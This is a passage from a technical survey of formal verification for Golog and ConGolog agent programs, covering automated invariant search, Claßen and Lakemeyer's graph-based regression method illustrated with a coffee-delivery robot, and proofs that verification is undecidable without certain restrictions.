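Much of the work went into an encoding that keeps proofs manageable. Situations are a datatype with one constructor for initial situations and one for do(a, s), from which PVS generates the induction axiom automatically. The pick operator takes a function from objects to programs, which avoids the need to define substitution into program text. Shapiro and colleagues define δ′ as reachable from δ if there are an infinite sequence of configurations and a number n such that the sequence starts at δ, reaches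 δ′ at position n, and makes a legal step at each position before that. Induction on n is then enough for proofs about reachability, whereas the second-order definition of Trans\* would require the user to supply a suitable relation and prove that it is the right one.

This logic can also express properties of infinite runs, since an infinite run is a sequence with a legal step at every position. But the proof that Shapiro and colleagues present is about termination. It shows that every ConGolog program whose loops are all bounded terminates, a lemma that users can apply to any such program or part of one. Their example application, a meeting scheduler with several agents, illustrates the specification language. The thesis *Specifying and verifying multiagent systems using the cognitive agents specification language (CASL)* gives a framework for verifying a ConGolog program part by part and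 proves some properties of three multiagent systems. A person has to find the main ideas of each proof, so none of this is automatic verification.

### Letting the machine find the invariant

Li and Liu (2015), in *Automatic Verification of Partial Correctness of Golog Programs*, automated the search for invariants. They extend regression from single actions to whole programs. To regress a formula φ through a test ψ?, they replace it with ψ ⊃ φ. For a choice between two programs, they take the conjunction of both results, and for a pick operator, they quantify over all objects. The triple {P} δ {Q} is true if P implies the result of regressing Q through δ, and this implication can be given to an ordinary first-order theorem prover.

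For a while loop with condition ϕ, the result has to be a formula η such that

- if η and ϕ hold, η still holds after one round of the body;
- if η holds and ϕ does not, the postcondition holds.

The system starts with the weakest formula that satisfies the second condition, "the postcondition holds or ϕ holds", and regresses it through the body. If the theorem prover cannot show that one round preserves it, the system adds a conjunct and tries again. Adding exactly what the regression requires would produce the weakest invariant, but the process may never stop. Li and Liu therefore guess a stronger formula, for example by dropping parts of a disjunction or replacing a variable with a constant.

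A guess that is too strong produces an invariant that is false when the loop begins. To prevent this, the system runs the program on a few small examples, called small models, and records the state at the start of each loop iteration. It discards any guess that is false in any of these states. The small models can also refute a triple, but only the theorem prover can establish one, because the proof must cover domains of any size. The system answers "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and a "yes" or "no" is always correct.

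Li and Liu's system verified 22 programs in nine domains, most of them adapted from earlier work on plans with loops. In half of the cases, the starting formula was already an invariant. The hardest program had two loops in a row and unstacked towers of blocks to collect the green ones. The system verified it in 46 seconds, with the invariant for the first loop that every green block is on the table, on another block, or already collected. Li and Liu also report failures on domains with arithmetic and on problems too large for the theorem prover.

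With a small change, the same method works for infinite runs. Li and Liu apply it to a program that performs arbitrary possible actions forever. This yields state constraints, which are formulas that hold in every executable situation, and so throughout every run of every program over the same axioms, whether or not the run ends. In the domain with the green blocks, the system found 17 constraints in 103 seconds, including that a collected block is not on the table. However, these constraints are derived without using the particular program, so they could not show that the coffee robot delivers only to people it has selected.

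### From predicates to an invariant

In 2016, Mo, Li and Liu, in *Automatic Verification of Golog Programs via Predicate Abstraction*, replaced the guessing heuristics with a systematic search. Predicate abstraction, a technique from software verification, builds formulas only from a finite set of candidate predicates. A simple program from their tests shows how a candidate becomes an invariant. An array has cells 1 to len, a pointer xpos starts at len, and the loop

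    while 0 < xpos do moveLeft

marks the current cell as visited and moves the pointer one cell left. The postcondition is that every cell has been visited.

1. The system starts with "every cell has been visited, or 0 < xpos". One round does not preserve this. If the pointer is at cell 1, the loop ends after the next move, and some other cell may still be unvisited.
2. To strengthen the formula, it collects predicates from the precondition, the postcondition, the loop's tests and the part of the formula that failed. It recombines them with the terms that occur in them. Here these include vis(x), "cell x has been visited".
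3. It combines the predicates into clauses, shortest first, and adds quantifiers and bounds on the variables. The bounds come from the program's own values and from the small models, and the system also tries each bound shifted by one.
4. It discards candidates that are false in a recorded state. With three cells, "all cells have been visited" is false before the first move. "All cells to the right of the pointer have been visited" is true in every round.
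5. For a surviving candidate, the solver Z3 checks that it implies the part that failed. If so, the system adds it and regresses again. This time one round preserves the formula, because the move marks the one cell that is newly to the right of the pointer.

The system also looks for equations and inequalities between numerical values by fitting them to the recorded states. It then checks each by regression. For a program that adds 1 in two nested loops until the sum is A · B, the system found the relations it needed in two seconds.

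The array program took one second to verify. But the axioms that Mo and colleagues print for it can't be the intended ones, because they leave the pointer with both its old and its new value after a move. Contradictory axioms make every triple provable, so the result is meaningful only if the implementation used different axioms.

The system verified five of six programs with arithmetic. Three took one or two seconds each, sorting an array took just under four minutes, and filling one array according to the contents of another took 444 seconds. The system failed on a program that visits every cell of a square grid, because the proof needs two new clauses at once and the search tries only one at a time. Trying pairs would make the search far too large.

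On the older programs, the general search was usually much slower than the 2015 heuristics. The table shows the average time per program in seconds, measured on different but comparable computers. Zeros mark domains where the starting formula was enough.

| Domain | Li and Liu | Mo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CornerA | 1.0 | 0 |
| Delivery | 1.5 | 150.2 |
| Green | 24.7 | 1,062.0 |
| Gripper | 3.0 | 815.7 |
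| Gripper+ | 17.7 | not listed |
| Logistics | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| Recycle | 15.5 | 483.5 |
| Transport | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trash | 0 | 0 |

Mo and colleagues write that the new system proves all the triples from 2015, but their table accounts for only 18 of the 22.

Mo and colleagues also verified winning strategies for three games, including one in which two players take turns removing one, two or three stones and whoever takes the last stone loses. The winning strategy is to leave a number of stones that has remainder 1 when divided by 4. Partial correctness is not enough here, because the program gets stuck if the strategy prescribes no move for some position. The triple "whenever the game ends, our player has won" does not cover such a run. They therefore verified a second triple, in which δ\* replaces the while loop and the postcondition is that the strategy has a move for the current position.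 Verification took 13 seconds for the first triple and 3 seconds for the second. Neither triple shows that the game ends, but it must, because every move removes at least one stone.

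## Searching the program's graph with regression

Claßen and Lakemeyer's 2008 method covers every step of a run, whereas an invariant describes only the state at the start of each round of a loop. The method turns the program into a finite graph and works backwards along the edges, using regression to compute a formula for each node. Nobody has to supply or guess an invariant, and the program may consist of several interleaved loops.

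### A graph of remaining programs

Each node in a program's characteristic graph pairs a program that may remain to be run with a termination condition, a formula that must hold for the run to end there. Each edge is labelled πx : t/ψ, where t is an action, ψ is the condition for taking it, and x lists the variables, if any, for which the program has to choose objects.

Claßen and Lakemeyer define the graph by induction, building the graph of a compound program from the graphs of its parts. In the list below, ⊥ is a formula that is always false, nil is the empty program, and the "first edges" of a graph are those that leave its initial node.

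- t: the nodes are ⟨t, ⊥⟩ and ⟨nil, ⊤⟩, and one edge with the action t connects them.
- φ?: the only node is ⟨nil, φ⟩. There are no edges, since a test is not a step.
- δ₁; δ₂: keep both graphs, and append "; δ₂" to every remaining program in the graph of δ₁. Wherever δ₁ may end, add copies of the first edges of δ₂, with the extra condition that δ₁ may end there.
- δ₁ | δ₂: a new initial node has copies of the first edges of both graphs. After one step the program has committed itself to one of them.
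- πy.δ: a new initial node has copies of the first edges of δ, each with y among its variables.
- δ₁ || δ₂: there is one node for every pair of nodes from the two graphs. An edge moves one member of the pair and leaves the other where it is.
- δ\*: a new initial node with the termination condition ⊤ has copies of the first edges of δ. Wherever a round of δ may end, the next round may begin.

The last case needs care if a round ends in a test. In the program (requestCoffee(Sue); ¬Empty(queue)?)\*, a new round may begin only if the queue is non-empty after the request. The definition printed in 2008 attaches this condition to the edge for the round's last action, where it would apply before the request. Read literally, it leaves this program without a second round. The fix is to treat the end of a round as in a sequence, copying the first edges of δ to each node where a round may end and adding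 that node's termination condition to them. The coffee program is unaffected because all its rounds end in an action. Hofmann and Claßen's *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) avoids the issue with a shorter definition, which starts from the whole program and adds every remaining program that a single step can reach.

The graph of the coffee program takes shape as follows. The sequence selectRequest(p); pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(p) gives a chain of four nodes. The pick operator puts the variable p on the first edge. The conditional adds the condition ¬Empty(queue) to that edge, and also adds an edge for wait with the condition Empty(queue). The loop identifies the end of each branch with its own start, and because it finishes with a test for falsity, every termination condition becomes ⊥. That leaves three nodes:

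- v₀: the start of the loop;
- v₁: pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(p), followed by the loop;
- v₂: bringCoffee(p), followed by the loop.

The environment's program, which forever performs some exogenous action, has one node and one edge that leads back to it. Interleaving it with the robot's program therefore adds no nodes, only one more edge at each of the three. The complete graph has seven edges:

| From | Edge | To |
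|---|---|---|
| v₀ | wait / Empty(queue) | v₀ |
| v₀ | πp : selectRequest(p) / ¬Empty(queue) | v₁ |
| v₁ | pickupCoffee | v₂ |
| v₂ | bringCoffee(p) | v₀ |
| each node | πa : a / Exo(a) | the same node |

Each edge also needs the precondition of its action, so the full condition for wait, for example, is Empty(queue) ∧ Poss(wait).

In v₁ and v₂, p is a variable, so a single node covers the infinitely many remaining programs in which the robot is about to serve Sue, Bill or anyone else. The size of the graph depends only on the program text. The dish robot of Claßen and colleagues has a program with two inner while loops, and its graph has two nodes however many rooms and dishes there are.

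### Labels and the step backwards

The graph records which part of the program remains but not the state of the office, so the method uses labels to describe that state. A label ⟨v, ψ⟩ consists of a node v and a formula ψ about the current situation. It stands for all configurations at v in which ψ holds, whatever their history, and there are usually infinitely many. For example, ⟨v₂, p = Sue⟩ covers every moment in every possible run at which the robot is about to bring Sue a coffee. It also covers configurations that no run reaches, but this does no harm.

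The pre-image of a set of labels describes the configurations from which one step leads into the set. To compute it, take each edge that ends at a labelled node and regress the label through the edge's action:

    edge    v′ —— πx : t/φ ——→ v
    label   ⟨v, ψ⟩
    gives   ⟨v′, R[∃x. φ ∧ [t]ψ]⟩

The formula inside R means that, for some choice of objects for x, the edge's condition holds now and ψ holds after t. Regression removes the operator [t], so the result is again a formula about the current situation. For example, with the label ⟨v₂, HoldingCoffee⟩ and the edge for pickupCoffee, the precondition gives ¬HoldingCoffee and [pickupCoffee]HoldingCoffee regresses to ⊤, so the new label is ⟨v₁, ¬HoldingCoffee⟩.

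Claßen and Lakemeyer give one procedure for each temporal operator. They keep a set of labels for each node, whereas Claßen and colleagues merge these into one formula by disjunction. In the merged form, with PRE for the pre-image, the procedures come to this:

    ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩Xφ:       X := PRE(φ at every node)

    ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩(φ U ψ):  X := ψ at every node
                   repeat  X := X ∨ (φ ∧ PRE(X))  until X no longer changes

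    ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩Gφ:       X := φ at every node
                   repeat  X := X ∧ PRE(X)  until X no longer changes

The answer is the formula at v₀, which is true in the current situation exactly when the program has a run of the required kind from there. As in the nine-configuration example for the mu-calculus, the procedure for "until" computes a least fixpoint and the one for "always" computes a greatest fixpoint, but here a formula represents each set. If φ or ψ contains program operators, the method handles the innermost first and replaces it with the resulting formula.

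The programs must have the form δ₁ω || … || δₖω, where endless loops run concurrently. The program for the coffee robot and its customers has this form. Properties of all runs need no further procedures, because each is the negation of a property of some run. For instance, φ always holds on all runs exactly when no run reaches a state where φ is false.

The safety property that nobody gets a coffee without having been selected is a good test of the "until" procedure. A violation for a person q would be a run of this kind:

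    ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩( ¬Occ(selectRequest(q)) U Occ(bringCoffee(q)) )

1. Initially every node has the label Occ(bringCoffee(q)), which means that the last action brought q a coffee.
2. In the first iteration, only the delivery edge from v₂ contributes anything. The label of v₂ now also allows HoldingCoffee ∧ p = q ∧ ¬Occ(selectRequest(q)).
3. In the second iteration, regression through the pickup adds ¬HoldingCoffee ∧ p = q ∧ ¬Occ(selectRequest(q)) at v₁.
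4. In the third, regression reaches the edge from v₀ to v₁. Through the action selectRequest(p), the formula ¬Occ(selectRequest(q)) becomes p ≠ q, which contradicts p = q. Nothing changes at v₀ or anywhere else, and the procedure stops.

The formula at v₀ is still Occ(bringCoffee(q)), which is false before the first action. Since q was arbitrary, the program never violates the property. The contradiction arises because the program uses the same p for selecting and delivering.

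### A run without any selection

Claßen and Lakemeyer illustrate the "always" procedure with a two-place queue and the formula for the idle robot, ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩Gψ, where ψ is ¬∃p Occ(selectRequest(p)) and means that the last action was not a selection. All three nodes start with the label ψ.

The pre-image contains seven labels, one for each edge. Three of them belong to v₀:

    request:  ∃a. Exo(a) ∧ Poss(a) ∧ [a]ψ
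    wait:     Empty(queue) ∧ Poss(wait) ∧ [wait]ψ
    select:   ∃p. ¬Empty(queue) ∧ Poss(selectRequest(p)) ∧ [selectRequest(p)]ψ

Regression simplifies each of these. The only exogenous actions are coffee requests, which are possible if the queue is not full. A request is not a selection, so ψ holds after it, and the first formula reduces to ¬Full(queue). Waiting is always possible and is not a selection either, so the second reduces to Empty(queue). After selectRequest(p), ψ is false, so the third reduces to ⊥. At v₀ the program can therefore make a step without selecting anyone exactly when the queue is not full, and the new label is ψ ∧ ¬Full(queue).

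The table shows what the labels require after each iteration. Every entry also includes ψ.

| Iteration | v₀ (start of loop) | v₁ (about to pick up) | v₂ (about to deliver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing more | nothing more | nothing more |
| 1 | at most one request | no coffee in hand, or at most one request | coffee in hand, or at most one request |
| 2 | no requests | no coffee in hand, or no requests | coffee in hand and at most one request, or no requests |
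| 3 | no requests | no coffee in hand and at most one request | coffee in hand and no requests |
| 4 | no requests | no coffee in hand and no requests | coffee in hand and no requests |
| 5 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

After n iterations, the labels describe the configurations from which the program can make n more steps without a selection. Suppose the robot is about to pick up a cup, its hand is empty, and one request is waiting. The robot can pick up the cup and deliver it, and one more person can ask for coffee. After these three steps, the queue is full and the robot must select someone. The configuration therefore satisfies the label of v₁ after the third iteration but not after the fourth.

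The final formula at v₀, ψ ∧ Empty(queue), is the exact condition for an endless idle run. The initial database contains Empty(queue), and ψ is true because no action has happened yet, so the robot can go on forever without selecting anyone. The computation uses the initial database only in this last step, so checking a different initial state requires only another entailment test.

### Three kinds of queue

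Although the queue can have infinitely many contents, the whole computation distinguishes only three cases:

    (Q1)  queue = list(e, e)
    (Q2)  ∃x. x ≠ e ∧ queue = list(x, e)
    (Q3)  ∃x∃y. x ≠ e ∧ y ≠ e ∧ queue = list(x, y)

A request turns Q1 into Q2 and Q2 into Q3, whoever makes it, and a selection does the reverse. No test in the program and no precondition depends on a particular person's name. The quantifier in "there is a request from somebody" merges the cases for different people. For the office with fifty employees and five places in the queue, this leaves six cases instead of 319 million possible queues.

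The number of cases the labels need also depends on the property. To check whether the robot might never select Sue, the labels have to record which places in the queue are hers. Each occupied place then holds either Sue or somebody else, so the number of cases is still finite, but a queue with two places has seven instead of three.

Claßen and Lakemeyer expected many practical applications to behave like this one. They had no proof at the time, and suggested that future work look for classes of theories on which the procedure always stops.

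### When the answer is correct

The soundness theorem states that if the computation for a property φ stops with the formula C[φ], then the theory entails φ if and only if the initial database entails C[φ]. Both entailments assume that actions with different names are different. The proof uses a lemma that the paths in the graph correspond exactly to the program's steps. After n iterations, the label at v₀ is a nested formula that describes all paths of up to n steps. If an iteration leaves the labels unchanged, longer paths cannot change them either.

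However, the theorem needs a further assumption that the paper does not state, namely that the program cannot get stuck. Consider this loop:

    loop:
      pickupCoffee

The robot can pick up one cup and then nothing more can happen. Under the definition of runs in ESG, this program has no runs, so ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩X HoldingCoffee is false. The procedure for "next" checks only whether a possible step leads to HoldingCoffee, finds the pickup, and returns ¬HoldingCoffee. The initial database entails this formula, so the method wrongly confirms the property. The procedure for "until" has the same weakness, because it looks for a finite path and does not check that the path continues. The procedure for "always" is not affected, because once its labels have settled, every configuration that satisfies them has a next step to another such configuration, so the path can continue forever.

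A standard solution is to first run the "always" procedure on the formula ⊤, which labels each node with the configurations from which the program can run forever. These labels are then conjoined with the target formula in the procedures for "next" and "until". For the coffee robot, this changes nothing if it starts without a cup, because no configuration it can then reach leads to a dead end.

Without this correction, the two procedures can report a run that does not exist, but they never miss a real one. When checking a safety property, the error can therefore only cause a false alarm. Most people would still want to know about that alarm, because it shows that the robot does something forbidden and then gets stuck. The error is more serious when checking that the robot can achieve something, because the method may confirm this when the robot can do so only on a path that leads to a dead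 end.

### Why the procedure may not stop

Claßen and colleagues identify two reasons why the computation may go on forever. One is that checking whether the labels have changed requires deciding whether two first-order formulas are equivalent, which no algorithm can do in general. A theorem prover will eventually find a proof if the formulas are equivalent, but may search forever if they are not.

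In practice, the verifier can set a time limit and treat an undecided pair of labels as different. This may add iterations or prevent the procedure from ever stopping, but it cannot make the answer wrong. For the coffee robot, simple rewriting such as replacing φ ∧ φ with φ is enough to detect that the labels have settled. *Vergo*, Claßen's open-source implementation, includes the coffee robot among its examples. It uses Prolog only to manipulate formulas and passes all inference to a first-order theorem prover, either E or Vampire. *Symbolic Verification of Golog Programs with First-Order BDDs* (Claßen, 2018) stores the labels as decision diagrams to keep them small.

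The other reason is that the labels themselves may never settle, even with a perfect equivalence test. Claßen and Lakemeyer remark that such examples are easy to find. Here is one, a robot that wanders through a building:

    loop:
      πy. (∃x. At(x) ∧ Door(x, y))?; goTo(y)

At(x) means that the robot is in room x, and Door(x, y) that a door connects x and y. The doors never change, and the successor state axiom for At is

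    □ [a]At(x) ≡ a = goTo(x) ∨ (At(x) ∧ ¬∃y. a = goTo(y))

The graph has one node, with one edge from it to itself. Suppose that every room has a door and that doors work in both directions, so the robot never gets stuck. Can it reach a laboratory? The property is ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩F∃x(At(x) ∧ Lab(x)), and the labels develop like this:

    start:        ∃x. At(x) ∧ Lab(x)
    iteration 1:  … ∨ ∃x∃y. At(x) ∧ Door(x, y) ∧ Lab(y)
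    iteration 2:  … ∨ ∃x∃y∃z. At(x) ∧ Door(x, y) ∧ Door(y, z) ∧ Lab(z)

After n iterations, the label means that there is a laboratory at most n doors away. For every n there is a building in which the nearest laboratory is n + 1 doors away, so no two successive labels are equivalent. Simplifying the formulas more cleverly would not help, because the procedure would have to reach a formula that means a laboratory is some finite number of doors away, and no first-order formula expresses this.

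The procedure doesn't stop even if the initial database describes a building with only three rooms. The equivalence test does not use the initial database, so it compares the labels for all possible buildings. It cannot assume the whole database, because the facts in it may no longer hold after a few actions. But the doors are fixed, so the test could safely assume the facts about them. The third iteration would then change nothing, because with three rooms, no laboratory that the robot can reach is more than two doors away.

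Each label in an "until" computation describes paths that exist, so if the initial database entails the label at v₀ after a few iterations, the answer is yes, provided that the program can't get stuck. A negative answer has to wait until the labels stop changing. For example, suppose we want to know whether a robot can reach a laboratory. If one is two doors away, two iterations are enough in a building of any size, but if there is no route to one, the computation may never give an answer. In an "always" computation, an early label can prove that there is no endless run, but not that there is one.

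Limiting the language to formulas whose equivalence is decidable solves only the first problem. Claßen and colleagues also restrict the effects of actions and the use of the pick operator so that the labels converge.

### Postconditions of programs that end

A small change adapts the method to programs that terminate. It now checks the formula ⟨δ⟩α, which means that some complete execution of δ ends with α true. The procedure first labels only the nodes where the program may end, each with the conjunction of its termination condition and α. It then adds pre-images, as for "until", stopping when nothing changes. Claßen and Lakemeyer state a soundness theorem adapted from the earlier one. Programs that might get stuck cause no problem here, because a finite path to a legal end is already a complete execution.

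The example is the program (πp. requestCoffee(p))\*, which sends any finite number of requests, and the task is to check whether the queue can be full afterwards. The graph has one node with one edge, and the program may stop at any time. The first label is Q3, which holds when the queue of two is full. Regression through a request gives Q2 in the first iteration and Q1 in the second. A request cannot leave the queue empty, so the next pre-image is ⊥ and the procedure stops. The result is the disjunction of Q1, Q2 and Q3. The initial database entails it, so the queue can be full.

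The same procedure automatically finds the invariant that Liu had to supply by hand for her block-stacking program. The program moves blocks while at least two are on the table, and its postcondition is that exactly one is there at the end. A counterexample would be an execution that ends with some other number. The program can end only if fewer than two blocks are on the table, so the first label is "no block is on the table". Its pre-image would require one move to clear a table with at least two blocks on it, which is impossible, so the procedure stops after one iteration. The postcondition is therefore guaranteed exactly if some block is on the table at the start, which is Liu's invariant.

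The procedure generally computes the exact weakest precondition, and Li and Liu's guessed invariants can succeed on loops where this computation runs forever. The computation never stops on Liu's example of the tower of even height, because the language of blocks has no formula for that weakest precondition. However, the graph also covers interleaved programs, to which neither Liu's rules nor this kind of invariant search applies.

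### Arbitrary temporal formulas

The coffee robot's liveness property lies outside the 2008 fragment because its F stands inside G without a program operator of its own, but it can still be verified. Fix a person q. A violation is a run on which q asks for coffee at some point and the robot never selects q afterwards. The "always" procedure for ¬Occ(selectRequest(q)) computes labels for all three nodes. The 2008 method keeps only the label at v₀, but the other two are also useful here because they describe what can happen if the program continues from the middle of a round. All three labels converge to formulas that require, among other things, that q is not in the queue. Immediately after q's request, q is in the queue, so no request can lead to a configuration from which the robot ignores q forever. The "until" procedure therefore finds no such configuration. Since q was arbitrary, the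 property holds for everyone.

This trick works because one can handle the two operators separately, one after the other. That is not possible for the version with a fairness condition, which requires service only on runs where the robot acts infinitely often. Whether a run is fair in this sense depends on the entire run, but a node's label describes a configuration, which may have both fair and unfair continuations.

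Quantifiers make the general case even harder. In propositional model checking, a formula has finitely many subformulas, and each has one truth value at each point of a run. The subformula F Occ(selectRequest(p)), however, has a separate truth value for each of infinitely many persons p. If the quantifier over p is inside a temporal operator, as in G∀p(Occ(requestCoffee(p)) ⊃ F Occ(selectRequest(p))), each request in a run can create a new obligation. With a two-place queue, at most two people are waiting at any time, but with an unlimited queue, the number of open obligations has no bound.

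Claßen and Lakemeyer's *On the Verification of Very Expressive Temporal Properties of Non-terminating Golog Programs* (2010) extended the method to arbitrary temporal formulas. Its algorithm follows classical model checking and adds techniques for unrestricted first-order quantification. In the same year, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce's *Situation Calculus-based Programs for Representing and Reasoning about Game Structures* handled nested properties differently. It starts from a first-order mu-calculus for games and replaces each fixpoint operator with a loop that regresses a formula until two successive versions are provably equivalent. Inner fixpoints can contain the variables of outer ones, so a property can constrain how a run continues without restarting the program. For games specified as programs, it reuses the characteristic graphs of 2008.

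## Why no algorithm can verify every program

The fixpoint procedures can run forever, and no algorithm always stops with the right answer for every program. Such an algorithm would give us a way to solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. Zarrieß and Claßen worked out which features of Golog make verification undecidable. They give three restrictions that together make the problem decidable:

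- every formula belongs to C2, which is first-order logic with only two variable names, plus counting quantifiers such as "there is at most one x";
- the program does not use the pick operator;
- the action theory is local-effect, so an action can change facts only about objects named in the action or in the axiom.

They then prove that lifting any one of these restrictions while keeping the other two makes the problem undecidable again. Two of the three proofs use the halting problem.

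### The halting problem and reductions

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. A head stands on one cell, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. Each of its rules has the form "in state q, if the cell holds b, write b′, go to state q′, and move the head one cell left, one cell right, or not at all". The machine halts when it reaches a final state. Turing machines can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited memory can.

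The halting problem is to determine, for any machine and any input, whether the machine ever halts on that input. Running the machine is not enough. If it halts, we eventually find out, but if it doesn't, we wait forever without an answer.

Suppose some algorithm H could always determine whether a given machine halts on a given input. We could then build a machine D that takes the description of a machine M and uses H to find out whether M halts on its own description. D runs forever if M would halt, and halts if M would run forever. When D runs on its own description, it therefore halts if and only if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

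The problem is just as hard for machines that start on an empty tape, because for any machine M and input u, one can build a machine that first writes u on the tape, returns to the start and then behaves like M.

The undecidability of the halting problem carries over to Golog verification by a reduction. Suppose we can mechanically translate any Turing machine T into a Golog program and a property that is true exactly if T halts. Then we could decide whether T halts by translating it and running a verifier that always answers correctly. No algorithm can do this for every T, so there can't be such a verifier. The translated programs don't have to be useful for controlling a robot, because a verifier for all programs would have to handle them too.

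### When a test can be any first-order sentence

The proof for the first restriction is the shortest and does not need a Turing machine. Take an empty initial database and a single action A that is always possible and changes nothing. The program is

    loop: A

Let α be any first-order sentence about things that no action can change, such as which rooms have a door between them. The property to check is EFα, which means that α can hold at some point. Since no action can affect α, it holds at some point exactly if it holds at the start. So EFα is true in every initial world exactly if α is true in every world, that is, if α is logically valid. Alonzo Church and Turing independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide validity for all first-order sentences.

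The program picks nothing and its action has no effects, so it meets the other two restrictions. The problem would be undecidable even without the loop, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a test α in a program can ever fail. Restricting formulas to C2 removes this obstacle, since an algorithm can decide whether a C2 sentence is valid. The other two proofs use only C2 formulas, so the undecidability they show comes from the program and the effects of its actions.

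### Building a tape with the pick operator

For the second proof, Zarrieß and Claßen allow the pick operator and keep the other two restrictions. They represent tape cells as objects and the machine's current condition as fluents:

- State_q, for each state q: the machine is in state q;
- Pos(x): the head is on cell x;
- Symbol_b(x), for each symbol b: cell x holds b;
- Visited(x): the head has been on cell x;
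- Right(x): x is the rightmost cell visited so far.

Another predicate, NextTo(x, y), means that y is the cell directly to the right of x, and no action changes it. At the start, all cells are blank and the head is on cell pos₀, the only visited cell. Every cell has a cell to its right.

Consider the rule "in state q₀, if the cell is blank, write 1, move right and go to state q₁". As program text, it becomes

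    πx. πy. ( State_q₀ ∧ Pos(x) ∧ Symbol_blank(x)
              ∧ NextTo(x, y) ∧ (Right(x) ≡ ¬Visited(y)) )?;
            step₁(x, y)

The first line of the test makes x the cell under the head and checks that the rule applies. The second line selects the cell to move to. If the head is at the right end of the used tape, y must be a cell that the head has never visited, which gives the program a fresh blank cell. If the head is further left, y must be a visited cell, so that the machine returns to the symbols it wrote earlier. Zarrieß and Claßen divide this condition between the test and the precondition of the action. Without Visited, the chain of neighbours could form a loop. The cell to the right of the last one might be pos₀, and the machine would then find old symbols where the tape should be blank.

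The action step₁(x, y) writes 1 in x, moves the head from x to y, changes the state from q₀ to q₁ and marks y as visited. If y is new, it also becomes the rightmost cell. For a rule that moves left, the second line of the test is NextTo(y, x) ∧ Visited(y). A rule that doesn't move the head needs only one pick, and its action takes the same cell for both arguments.

The whole program is an endless loop around a choice between these pieces, one per rule. Suppose the machine has two more rules. In state q₁ on a blank, it writes 1, moves left and goes to q₂. In state q₂ on a 1, it goes to the final state without moving. The program then has this run, where n₁ is the cell to the right of pos₀:

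| Action | State | Head | Visited cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | q₀ | pos₀ | blank |
| step₁(pos₀, n₁) | q₁ | n₁ | 1, blank |
| step₂(n₁, pos₀) | q₂ | pos₀ | 1, 1 |
| step₃(pos₀, pos₀) | final | pos₀ | 1, 1 |

The machine halts if and only if the program has a run that reaches the final state in some initial world, so a verifier for these programs would decide the halting problem.

Each action changes facts only about the one or two cells it names, so the theory is local-effect. But the loop can pick different cells in every round, which gives the program infinitely many actions. Without the pick operator, the program text could name only finitely many cells, and the tape would have a fixed length.

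The printed axioms require every cell to have a right neighbour, but they also allow a cell to have several left neighbours. When the head moves left, the program could then pick the wrong one, and it might reach a final state that the real machine never reaches. An additional axiom that gives every cell at most one left neighbour prevents this, and C2 can express it. Another repair, which needs no counting, makes NextTo a fluent that starts out empty. The program adds the pair (x, y) to it whenever it moves from the right end x to an unvisited object y. The program then builds the tape as it runs, and any unused object can serve as the next cell.

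Claßen and colleagues state the same result for context-free theories, in which the effects of an action do not depend on the current values of fluents. The simulation still works under this restriction because the program's tests can check those values instead.

### Building a tape with the effects of actions

The third proof forbids the pick operator but allows actions to have any effects that C2 can describe. Each rule of the machine becomes an action without parameters, and the program is just

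    loop: step₁ | step₂ | … | stepₙ

This text mentions no cells at all. The preconditions check the state and the symbol under the head, and the successor state axioms find the next cell. For a rule that moves right, the axiom for the position of the head comes to

    [step₁]Pos(x) ≡ ∃y. Pos(y) ∧ NextTo(y, x)

After the action, the head is on x if it was previously on a cell directly to the left of x. The action changes a fact about x without naming x, so it is not local-effect. The quantifier in the axiom now replaces the pick operator.

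The program no longer selects a single cell, so if pos₀ has two right neighbours, the head moves to both at once. Zarrieß and Claßen therefore treat all cells at the same distance from pos₀ as one tape cell, and each write action puts its symbol on all of them. A precondition blocks every action if a right neighbour of a rightmost cell has already been visited, so in a world where the chain bends back on itself, the program gets stuck and never reaches a false result. Some world contains a proper endless chain of cells, and there the program simulates the machine step by step. The final state is again reachable exactly if the machine halts.

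Zarrieß and Claßen conclude that all three restrictions are necessary. This is true in the sense that none can simply be dropped, but the proofs do not exclude weaker or different restrictions that also make verification decidable. For example, both simulations need an unlimited number of visited cells, so neither works if there is a fixed bound on how many facts can hold at a time.

### Complete knowledge of the initial state

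In the proof about first-order tests, the initial database is empty, so a verifier has to consider every possible world. The proof doesn't settle whether the problem becomes decidable if the initial state is fully known.

*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) describes complete information as a finite table of all the facts that hold at the start, over a given infinite set of objects, so that the theory describes exactly one world. The paper also shows that an algorithm can evaluate any first-order sentence in a situation where only finitely many facts hold. Such a table therefore removes the obstacle from the first proof.

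The obstacle from the pick operator remains even when the start is completely known. In the version of the simulation where the program builds NextTo as it runs, and a cell without a symbol counts as blank, four facts describe the start completely: the machine is in state q₀, the head is on pos₀, pos₀ is visited, and pos₀ is the rightmost visited cell. Yet no algorithm can determine for every machine whether the program, which may run for an unlimited number of steps, ever reaches the final state.

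For programs without picks, a finite table does help. Objects not mentioned in the table, the axioms or the program are interchangeable, so no axiom can single out one of them as the next tape cell. Only finitely many different states can arise, so the simulation fails. The simulation works if the complete description includes an endless chain of cells, such as the natural numbers in their usual order, but no finite table can list such a chain.

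### Safety, liveness and degrees of undecidability

Zarrieß and Claßen call the unrestricted verification problem "highly undecidable", a term that logicians usually reserve for problems far harder than the halting problem. They don't prove that it is this hard. Both of their simulations concern only whether a run can reach the final state, which shows that verification is at least as hard as the halting problem. One can prove a stronger result by checking different properties of the same programs.

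Take the simulation with the pick operator and the four initial facts. The safety property

    AG ¬State_final

is true exactly if the machine never halts. If it is false, an algorithm can discover this by trying all finite runs in order of length, since unused cells are interchangeable and each length needs only finitely many cases. If the property is true, the search may never end. So a verifier can always find a violation eventually, but it can't always confirm that there is none.

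For liveness properties, even finding violations can be impossible. Let q be some state of the machine, and consider the requirement that the machine returns to q again and again:

    A GF( State_q ∧ ¬Fail )

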